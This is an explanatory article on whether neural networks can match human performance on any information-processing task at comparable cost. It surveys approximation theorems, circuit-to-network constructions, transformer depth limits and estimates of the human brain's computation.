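# Whether neural networks can match human performance on any information-processing task at comparable cost

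## What the assumption claims and how it could be tested

The efficient functional approximation assumption is the claim that for every information-processing task a human can do, some neural network can do it equally well with comparable resources. Neural networks are computer programs, loosely inspired by brain tissue, that underlie today's chatbots, translation services and image recognition. The assumption has no standard name. Researchers have argued over all or part of it since the 1970s, usually while pursuing another question, such as how soon computers would catch up with people.

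An information-processing task is defined by which outputs count as good for which inputs, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. In speech transcription, for example, the input is sound, the output is text, and the text is good to the extent that it matches what the speaker said, whether or not the system producing it resembles a brain. *The New Associationism* (2026), a philosophy paper on what deep learning can teach us about human minds, similarly favours comparison at this functional level because an analogy drawn there does not depend on details of implementation.

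"Comparable cost" means within a factor of ten of the human figure on a named resource. Ten is a convention, and others might pick three or a hundred, but the claim could never be shown false without some number.

### Networks, training and running

A neural network is a large mathematical function built out of simple units, which usually sit in layers. Each unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the units before it and outputs

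y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where φ is a simple fixed rule, for instance "keep positive numbers, turn negative ones into zero". The weights w and the offset b are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Training sets them. In the most common form, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Running the network comes afterwards: the parameters stay fixed and a new input passes through the layers.

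Computation is measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on real-valued numbers), and its speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). Running cost is what a trained network consumes each time it performs the task. Training cost is the computation, energy and data used to produce the network. The two can differ greatly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reports that ResNet-152, a network that sorts images into categories, takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more, to train.

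A language model is a network that reads and writes text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. An agent may run its network thousands of times in one task, and its running cost is the total cost of those runs.

### Existence, running cost and training cost

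The assumption is easily confused with a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker one, the existence claim, is that some network, however large, can do the task. The assumption itself, the running claim, is that some network can do the task at comparable running cost. The stronger one, the training claim, is that people can also find such a network by training, at comparable cost.

Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* states the standard result that for any function, some network outputs its value, or a close approximation, for every input. The result doesn't limit the network's size. For example, a network could transcribe every possible ten-second sound clip perfectly by encoding a table that lists each clip beside its correct transcript. At 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, a clip is 2,560,000 bits long, so the table would have 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, far too many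 to store in the observable universe. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, argues for the more useful claim that any function a computer can compute efficiently also has a deep network whose size grows as a polynomial in the number of bits, though that polynomial could still include a factor of a million.

The running claim looks much stronger for speech than the table suggests. Drexler (2019), in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, cites Deep Speech 2, a network from the Chinese company Baidu that approached or exceeded human accuracy in transcribing English and Mandarin. It needs roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Carlsmith's best guess is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does, so on that guess the network uses a millionth of the brain's computation. The running claim would then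 fail for transcription only if the task occupied less than a ten-millionth of the brain, equivalent to about ten thousand neurons, which seems very unlikely.

The same example can fail the training claim when training is measured by data rather than computation. Drexler puts the training computation for English and Mandarin at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes hours on a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while a child takes years. But he also lists the need for enormous amounts of training data among the shortcomings of current methods. Nothing suggests that transcribing a language with a few thousand speakers and hardly any recordings would require a bigger network than transcribing English, so the running claim presumably holds for that language. The training claim fails on data, however, because nobody could train that network from scratch in the way Baidu trained Deep Speech 2, yet local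 children still learn the language.

Some practitioners have treated training as the easy part. In O'Reilly's interview *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, says the primary question is whether a model can represent a good solution for some setting of its parameters. If it can, he says, the rest is "only a matter of getting the data and training it".

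Complexity theory gives some reason to doubt that training can always find the right weights with a realistic amount of computation, even when those weights exist. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with just two hidden units and one output unit, all simple on-off switches, can correctly classify a given set of examples. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem without the running time growing impractically fast as the cases get larger. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this worst-case result does not make practical training hard, but concludes that the existence of the right weights gives no general reason to expect training to find them with a realistic amount of computation. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems, places training to optimality in a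 class at least as hard, even for the simplest networks. However, a network does not need optimal weights to match human performance, and engineers routinely train networks that transcribe as well as a good typist.

Attempts to prove that machine learning cannot reach human-like behaviour also have problems. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that such a proof must not hand-pick impossible cases. For example, no learner can predict what a person will write using a secret one-time pad (a random key for encrypting a single message), but this failure is hardly interesting. People also have limited working memory, and if the training data include the intermediate steps of their reasoning, the learning problem may become much easier. So theory has neither proved the training claim nor ruled it out.

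Whether the cost of training counts as "comparable" also depends on whether it is assigned to a single network or divided among all the uses of its copies. Every person has to learn to transcribe from scratch, but a trained network can be copied, and Drexler notes that this spreads the training cost over an indefinitely large number of copies and uses. Once ResNet-152 has processed a billion images, for example, its training cost per image is no more than the cost of running it on one image.

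### Which resources, and which people

So far "cost" has mostly meant computation. Energy, physical size, data and money are separate resources, and a network can match a person on one but fall far short on another. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, distinguishes operations per joule, operations per cubic millimetre, the delay before an answer, the size of the circuit, and the number of observations needed to learn. Computation itself also involves several quantities. Carlsmith warns that a machine with plenty of FLOP/s sits idle if it cannot store the information it needs or move it fast enough. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, and so used extra computation to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

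Comparing energy use can also give a different result from comparing money spent. The brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine drawing a thousand times as much would fail the factor-of-ten test, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, which is less than the US minimum wage. For paid work, a better comparison is the expenditure curve, which plots the score an agent or a person reaches on a task against the money spent.

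"As well as a human" is equally vague. The human might be an average adult or an expert in the field, and comparison with an expert also raises the question of reliability. A network could equal a court interpreter in average quality and still reverse the meaning of one sentence in fifty, which no court would accept. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), sets the standard at the mathematician John von Neumann's ability to invent new science and technology. He compares his estimate with a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, whose median of 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s he thinks is too high by a factor of more than 3,000, though the Metaculus question sets a far lower standard than his. Byrnes suspects that the easier test could end up being passed with more compute, because a huge and wasteful model might pass it by brute force,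 while the harder test would require new ideas that also happen to be efficient.

Anyone who claims that a network matches human performance also has to specify the range of inputs. By 2020, networks could sort pictures into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy. But in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study, Carlsmith (2020) declines to call this a clear match with people. Tiny deliberate changes to a picture could make the networks misclassify it, they usually worked from smaller images than the visual cortex receives, and people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, though he is not sure how to count them.

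### Existing hardware and possible hardware

The number of FLOP a network needs depends mostly on the network, but its energy use and volume depend on the hardware it runs on, so the same network can fail the assumption on one chip and satisfy it on another. Conventional computers, for example, keep memory and processing apart and use energy to move data between them, while the brain keeps the two together.

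This makes it necessary to say whether the assumption concerns existing hardware or any hardware that physics allows. *Brain Efficiency* explains that if the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than the practical physical limit, engineers have roughly a factor of a million left to gain, and a network that is less energy-efficient than the brain today may overtake it later. If the brain is already close to the limit, they have no such room for improvement. A failure on current chips therefore counts only against the claim about existing hardware, unless someone shows that no better machine is possible.

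### How evidence bears on a universal claim

Written out, the assumption says that for every task t there is a network N such that

quality(N, t) ≥ quality(human, t) and cost(N, t) ≤ 10 × cost(human, t).

One clear counterexample would refute the assumption, while successes, however many, support it only by induction. In practice, a counterexample is hard to establish because it must be a task for which no network meets both conditions. A network that fails at a task today may lack the right data or enough training.

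A mathematical proof could rule out every network at once, and such proofs exist for weaker devices. *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, also by Sutskever, gives the example of sorting N numbers of N bits each with a Boolean circuit (a network of and, or and not gates). A circuit with only two hidden layers must be gigantic to do this. He considers neural networks more powerful because each unit performs a threshold operation, which a tiny Boolean circuit cannot do. Nobody has proved a comparable limit on neural networks for an everyday human task.

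A more practical test is to measure how the resources needed grow with problem size. In *Benchmarking the human brain against computational architectures*, van Valkenhoef, Schuman and Walther (2023) gave people computational problems of increasing size and compared their efficiency with known complexity classes, treating the brain as a black box. If human effort grew slowly while the resources needed by every known network grew rapidly, that would be a serious candidate for a counterexample, because the gap would soon exceed any fixed factor. They found no such gap. A simulated brain-like computer with a limited field of view and some added noise reproduced the human results well, and they saw no sign of a quantum advantage at the scales people can handle. This mildly supports the assumption, but only on a narrow set of problems.

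Generalizing from successes also risks selection bias. Drexler compares brains and machines on image recognition, speech and translation. Networks were already doing well on these tasks, since otherwise there would have been no running cost to report. Successes are stronger evidence when researchers choose the tasks from ordinary human work before knowing how well networks will do.

### The argument from the brain's existence

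The simplest argument for the assumption is that the human brain is a neural network that already does every task in question. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses, and it fits in a skull and runs on the power of a dim light bulb. So a network of that size and power use can do all these tasks.

Sutskever makes a more specific claim about quick tasks. A neuron fires no more than about 100 times a second, so if a person can recognise a face in a tenth of a second, the neurons involved have had time to fire only about ten times in sequence. He concludes that a large artificial network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* cautions that this is not scientific fact, since real neurons may be much more powerful than artificial ones. The argument also limits only the number of sequential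 steps. It leaves open how many units must work in parallel at each step, and those units would account for most of the computation.

Both versions have a gap because the meaning of "network" changes halfway through, from the living cells of a brain to weighted sums computed on chips. Carlsmith compares converting between the two to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. The steel bridge proves that a river of this width can be crossed. You can use it to estimate how many bricks are enough only if you can work out how many do the job of a given amount of steel, and even then a cleverer design might need far fewer.

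How much arithmetic it takes to match a neuron is very uncertain. If one signal across one synapse is equivalent to about one FLOP, matching the brain takes relatively little compute. Carlsmith also mentions deep-network models of single neurons which, scaled up, could suggest around 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, a million times his best guess. But the assumption only requires matching human performance, and that may well not require reproducing each neuron faithfully. Byrnes compares reproducing neurons to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor, which works but is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying them directly.

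### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec began estimating how much computing power would match the brain's in the early 1970s, after simple stereo vision proved too much for his laboratory's mainframe. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounts that his first figure for the whole brain, 10¹² operations per second, came from counting switching events. It rose to 10¹³ and then 10¹⁴ as he scaled up from the retina, first by number of neurons and later by volume. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) derives the last figure by taking the retina to do the work of 1,000 million instructions per second and the brain to be 100,000 times larger. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy was in effect accepting a very strong running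 claim, though for programs in general rather than networks, and attributing all the difficulty to finding the program.

In 2019, Drexler brought trained networks into the comparison by comparing the share of a machine that a task uses with the share of the brain it might use. In 2020, Carlsmith granted the existence claim in his opening sentence and devoted a book-length report to the running claim, setting aside how hard the software would be to create. In 2023, Byrnes treated the brain's computation as an upper bound and concluded that a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough.

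These estimates cover only the computation needed to run a system. For training, Byrnes estimates that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about ten million times lower when he bases it on brains than when he extrapolates from language models, and he has no great explanation for the difference.

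## What approximation theory guarantees about network size

The best-known theoretical support for the existence claim is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for networks with a single hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the input and the output. With N hidden units, such a network computes

G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(yⱼ·x + θⱼ), summing over j = 1 to N.

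Here x is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, yⱼ·x is a weighted sum of them, θⱼ is an offset, and αⱼ is the weight that the output gives to unit j. The rule σ must be continuous and approach 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very large ones. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of f for every x. Functions that sort inputs into categories jump at the boundaries between categories, so they are not continuous. He proved that a network can still sort inputs correctly everywhere except on a set whose total volume is as small as you like.

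Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that σ can be any continuous, bounded rule that isn't constant. Polynomials fail because adding up units that each compute a polynomial of degree d gives another polynomial of degree d or less. ReLU, the rule that turns negative numbers into zero, is unbounded, but Hornik's argument still covers it because ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so it is bounded.

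Neither theorem sets a useful limit on N. Hornik's requires "sufficiently many hidden units", and Cybenko strongly suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) gives an explicit construction, which uses its units to place a separate spike over every possible input and scale each spike to the desired output. The resulting network is a lookup table, like the one for ten-second sound clips.

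### Why most functions are out of reach

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) uses a counting argument to show that a cleverer construction would not help in general. Take functions that receive n yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 2ⁿ possible combinations, and a function can give either answer to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions, which is 16 for two inputs and more than 10¹⁹ for six. Picking out one of M possibilities takes log₂ M bits, so a scheme that can describe any of these functions needs 2ⁿ bits. Once n exceeds 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe, and even a black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 inputs.

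A network's parameters are one such description. With a given wiring, P parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16P) functions, so a typical function needs at least about 2ⁿ/16 parameters. Exceptions are rare, because only one function in 1,024 could have a description even ten bits shorter than the full 2ⁿ bits.

The same limit applies to brains. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses, including its place in the wiring, accounts for 100 bits, the brain holds 10¹⁷ bits, too few to specify a typical function of just 57 yes-or-no inputs. The counting argument therefore provides no counterexample to the assumption, because people can't compute typical functions either. The tasks that people can do all belong to the tiny minority of functions that a brain has enough bits to specify, and it is an open question whether a network of similar size can do all these tasks too.

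Lin and colleagues think physics explains much of what makes real tasks special. Their example is a model of the air pressure that a microphone records at n moments. If the model involves only single readings and pairs of readings, it needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, or about 128 million for one second of sound at 16,000 samples a second. The number falls to 2n, or 32,000, if only neighbouring moments interact directly, and to three if the same rules also hold at every moment.

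Real speech is more complicated than that. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such simplicity can disappear when some variables are hidden, or when an observer sees only a scrambled version of them. For text, drawings and music, they argue only that what people make should resemble the natural data that inspired it more than it resembles random functions. That seems right, but it gives no estimate of how large a network for language has to be.

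### Copying a circuit step by step

A function can also be cheap because some procedure computes it in few steps, whatever its connection to physics. Kratsios and colleagues start from a circuit that computes the function, replace each gate with a small ReLU network, and leave the wiring alone. With 1 for true and 0 for false, four of their replacements are:

| Gate | Replacement network | Nonzero parameters |
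|---|---|---|
| NOT a | ReLU(1 − a) | 3 |
| a AND b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 4 |
| a OR b | ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)) | 6 |
| a XOR b (exactly one is true) | ReLU(ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)) | 8 |

Consider a circuit that adds one column of two binary numbers. Its inputs are the digits a and b and the digit c carried over from the previous column. It has five gates:

p = a XOR b

digit = p XOR c

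carry = (a AND b) OR (p AND c)

If all three inputs are 1, the network for the first gate gives p = ReLU(2 − 2) = 0, and the second gives a digit of ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. The two AND networks give ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(0) = 0, and the OR network combines these into ReLU(1 − 0) = 1. The carry and the digit are both 1, which makes 11, or three in binary.

This network has 10 ReLU units and 30 parameters. Chaining 64 copies, each passing its carry to the next, gives a network with 1,920 parameters that adds any two 64-digit binary numbers. A lookup table for the same task would need 2¹²⁸ rows, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

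A circuit with S gates of these four kinds can be converted into a network with at most 8S parameters. Kratsios and colleagues extend the method to many other operations. For example, a single network whose size grows as k³ finds the shortest distance between every pair of k towns, whatever the lengths of the roads.

They conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks", but this is true only if the network can be as large as the task requires. Each step can also require a much larger network than in the adder. Multiplying two B-bit numbers bit by bit takes a network whose depth and width both grow as B². When Kratsios and colleagues unroll a program into a network that never reuses a unit, the network grows roughly as the square of the program's running time, so a program of a million steps needs about 10¹² units. Running one small network in a loop avoids most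 of this growth, just as an ordinary computer reuses the same processor at every step.

### Sparsity and depth

Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues call a function compositionally sparse if it breaks down into small functions, each with only a few inputs. The number of small functions must grow only polynomially with the number of inputs to the whole function. Poggio and Maia Fraser conjectured that every efficiently computable function has this property, and Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Dubach and Poggio proved it in *Position* (2025).

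The proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. What happens at each place on the tape depends only on nearby symbols and the machine's internal state. Poggio represents successive states of the tape as layers of a circuit, so that each gate needs at most about three inputs, and then replaces the gates with small networks.

The reduction in parameters can be huge. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) gives the example of a generic function of 1,000 variables with limited smoothness, which standard methods need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters to approximate to within 0.1. If the function instead combines its variables two at a time, in a tree of 999 steps, the same formula gives about 100 parameters per step, or roughly 100,000 in all, ignoring constant factors.

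Errors can build up, though. If every step can double an incoming error, ten layers of steps can turn a small error at each layer into a final error about a thousand times larger. The network then has to compute each step more precisely, which makes it bigger. The adder avoids this because its gates return exactly 0 or 1.

Networks can exploit this kind of structure only if they are deep enough. Lin and colleagues show that four units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy. A tree of such multipliers can therefore multiply 64 real numbers with 63 × 4 = 252 units in several layers, while a network with one hidden layer needs at least 2⁶⁴ units, more than 10¹⁹. This gap disappears if every input is 0 or 1, because the product is then 1 only when all the inputs are 1, and a single unit can check this by adding them up.

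Poggio also cites a result by Matus Telgarsky about functions that zigzag. Each extra layer can fold the line over on itself, doubling the number of zigzags, so 20 layers can produce about a million. A much shallower network needs exponentially more units to match this.

These results don't show which human tasks take little computation. The theorem about compositional sparsity covers every efficient program, including those whose running time grows as the tenth power of the input length. It also proves only that a sparse network exists, and Poggio notes that training often needs a much larger, denser network to find the sparse solution.

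### From circuits to brains

The circuit argument improves on the observation that the brain is itself a neural network, because it connects living cells to the weighted sums of artificial networks. Suppose a person performs a task through S elementary steps, each depending on a few quantities at limited precision. Replacing each step with a small artificial network of size c then gives a network of size cS that performs just as well. However, nobody knows how large c is. The running claim requires both c and S to be small enough, while the argument shows only that they are finite.

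The size of S depends on what counts as a step, which might be a signal crossing a synapse, an electrical change in one branch of a neuron, or a collision between molecules. The argument works at any level of detail that captures everything relevant to the task, but S is vastly greater for molecules than for synapses, and a bound based on molecules would be useless in practice. The assumption therefore requires that some fairly coarse level capture everything relevant.

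Noise gives some reason to expect that the brain's performance doesn't depend on exact molecular detail. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in a neuron, so a brain that relied on their exact positions could hardly perform the same task twice. Noise also limits how precisely a network needs to copy a neuron. If a neuron's signal varies randomly by one part in a thousand, for example, about ten bits are enough to record it.

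The noise is not a serious obstacle, because a network can receive random numbers as additional inputs. This also handles tasks in which randomness is useful, such as bluffing at poker. Kratsios and colleagues prove that if a circuit uses random bits and gives the right answer with a fixed probability above one half, a network without randomness can compute the same function. But the width and depth of their network both grow in proportion to the size of the circuit times the number of input bits, so the network would be very large for a task with a million inputs.

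A more radical objection is that the brain does something no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose argued this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starting from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove. Suppose some algorithm captured everything human mathematicians can establish. According to Penrose, mathematicians who understood the algorithm could see that it was sound, and hence that its Gödel sentence was true, even though the algorithm could not prove it. He concluded that mathematical understanding is not an algorithm and probably depends on undiscovered physics. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons, are responsible.

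The weak step is the assumption that mathematicians could see that the algorithm was sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, among others, replied that an algorithm describing a human mathematician might be far too complicated for anyone to verify. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the algorithm that describes them may not be sound. The physics has problems too. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum superpositions of the kind Penrose needs would last at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, while neurons work over milliseconds. Hameroff and others dispute the calculation.

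Even if Penrose were right, the existence claim would still hold. Only functions with infinitely many possible inputs can be non-computable. A person takes in a finite amount of information in a lifetime, at finite precision, so the function from a person's inputs to their responses has finitely many possible inputs, and Kratsios and colleagues' spike construction covers every such function. The network might be absurdly large, so Penrose's objection could still undermine the running claim, but only if the unknown physics gave people an advantage at some task that no network of reasonable size could match. Nobody has found such a task.

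Poggio, more moderately, accepts that a computer could probably simulate the brain in principle, but notes that the cost might grow exponentially. He considers language and reasoning good candidates for efficient computation because their structure is obviously compositional. He is less sure about emotions, drives and the regulation of the body, which may depend on tightly coupled, continuous processes. However, he doesn't identify any brain function whose cost is known to be exponential, and tight coupling alone doesn't make the cost exponential. Weather models, for example, also simulate a tightly coupled, continuous system. A network that replaced a nurse would have to comfort patients well, but it wouldn't have to reproduce the nurse's hormone levels to do so.

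### Sequential steps and written-out reasoning

A network can have many units but too few layers for a task that requires many steps in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer lets every position in the text gather information from other positions and then process it. A model with 100 layers uses the same 100 layers for each new token, however hard the question is. Sutskever equates ten layers with a tenth of a second of human thought, so a single pass through this model would correspond to about a second.

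Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that circuits of fixed depth, whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on, can simulate a single pass of a transformer if its numerical precision grows only slowly with input length. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits, and therefore a single pass of such a transformer, cannot solve certain problems at every input length, though nobody has proved it. One of these problems is tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps, which a patient person can do one swap at a time.

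Some problems with many sequential steps can be solved in far fewer rounds. Combining 1,000 swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. A transformer with enough layers could therefore combine them all in one pass. Other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, have no known shortcut of this kind.

Transformers can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass, so 1,000 tokens give it 1,000 passes in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, suitably designed transformers can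 solve the cups problem at any length. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

The model has to run the full network for every token. Each parameter in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If it worked through a circuit by writing one token per gate, it would do all of that computation for an operation that an ordinary chip does with a few transistors. Adding numbers this way takes polynomial time but is extremely inefficient, so a polynomial-time guarantee is weak evidence of comparable cost.

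The comparison looks much better for models on tasks that people also do slowly. A model that wrote down the order of all five cups after each of 1,000 swaps would produce about 5,000 tokens and use roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP. A person who followed one swap per second would need 1,000 seconds, in which the whole brain would use 10¹⁸ FLOP by Carlsmith's best guess. The model could use a thousand times as much computation before it matched that total, although only part of the person's brain would be working on the cups.

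## How much computation the human brain performs

The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain depends on a few biological quantities, some of which neuroscientists know only to within a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Estimate for an adult brain |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion, usually rounded to 10¹¹ |
| Other cells | 85 billion |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 to 1 spike per neuron per second |
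| Mass | about 1.5 kg |
| Power | about 20 watts |

Carlsmith uses or cites these figures. A spike is a brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends down a long fibre to its synapses with other neurons. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and the synapse's weight is the typical size of this change. The receiving neuron collects these changes through its branches, called dendrites, and fires its own spike if its voltage passes a threshold.

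The average firing rate is especially hard to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates of the brain's computation used 100 as the average. But firing uses energy, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated an average of 0.16 for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Recordings may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

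### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, and he takes the mechanistic method most seriously. It adds up the arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's signals in enough detail to perform the same tasks. For signals at synapses, the calculation is

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second,

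(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

One FLOP per spike could be enough because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage when one arrives. The upper figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this.

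The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to check every neuron many times a second, whether or not any spikes have arrived. The cost depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
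| ReLU unit | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane. The Izhikevich model reproduces many of the same firing patterns with just two equations. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, so he uses 10¹⁷ as the high end for firing too.

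Learning probably increases the brain's computation by only a small factor. Training artificial networks in the usual way takes roughly twice as much computation as running them, and several neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed favoured a similar figure for the brain. Other changes in the brain are too rare to add much. In adult mice, for instance, only 3–5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. The total therefore stays at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

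The weakest step in estimating the brain's computation is deciding what to count. A computer that updated every synapse every millisecond, even when no spike arrived, would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and each could take several FLOP. Neuroscientists can't yet check such choices against a working model of even a simple animal. The connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* were mapped by 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

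Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The range is so wide that the assumption's factor-of-ten test is hard to apply to the whole brain. A network that needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to do everything a person does would use a thousand times as much computation as the brain if the low estimate of 10¹³ is right, and a tenth as much if the high estimate of 10¹⁷ is right.

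### Estimates from function, energy and communication

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, then scales the machine's computation up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina and Drexler's comparison with trained networks both use this method. Ray Kurzweil used a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation took about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would take about 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

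The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is his claim that 10⁹ calculations per second could do all the work of a retina. Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, and these networks use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. A retina has about a million output cells, so if each one needed its own network, the retina would take at least 10¹³ FLOP/s. Scaling up from the retina to the brain by Moravec's factor of 100,000 then gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ten thousand times his figure. But Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence, and the retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

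The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second.

A similar calculation by Anders Sandberg, which Carlsmith cites, gives about 2 × 10²² bits erased per second. Erasures are hard to convert into FLOP because Landauer's principle doesn't limit computation that erases nothing, and it doesn't rule out a brain process that takes many FLOP to reproduce for each bit erased. Still, the real figure is probably far below the bound. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the theoretical minimum energy. If that held across the brain, the bound would fall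 to roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits per second.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts measured this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine follows links in a large network. Counting each spike through a synapse as following one link, it estimated 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS for the brain. The computers it looked at performed about 10¹² FLOP/s for every 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the brain need not have the same balance of communication and arithmetic as a supercomputer. If it is unusually good at communication, which seems likely given how much of it is wiring, this estimate is too high. Carlsmith didn't vet the estimate and mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

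### The case for a lower figure

Byrnes accepts the mechanistic approach but argues for lower numbers at almost every step. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because he thinks the figure of 10¹⁵ comes from wrongly assuming that every neuron has as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. This leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second. He allows one FLOP per spike and suspects that even this is more than needed. In one model of pyramidal cells that he finds plausible, a cluster of synapses triggers a pulse in a dendrite only if all of them are active together, so a computer could replace much of the cell's work with a few AND and OR operations.

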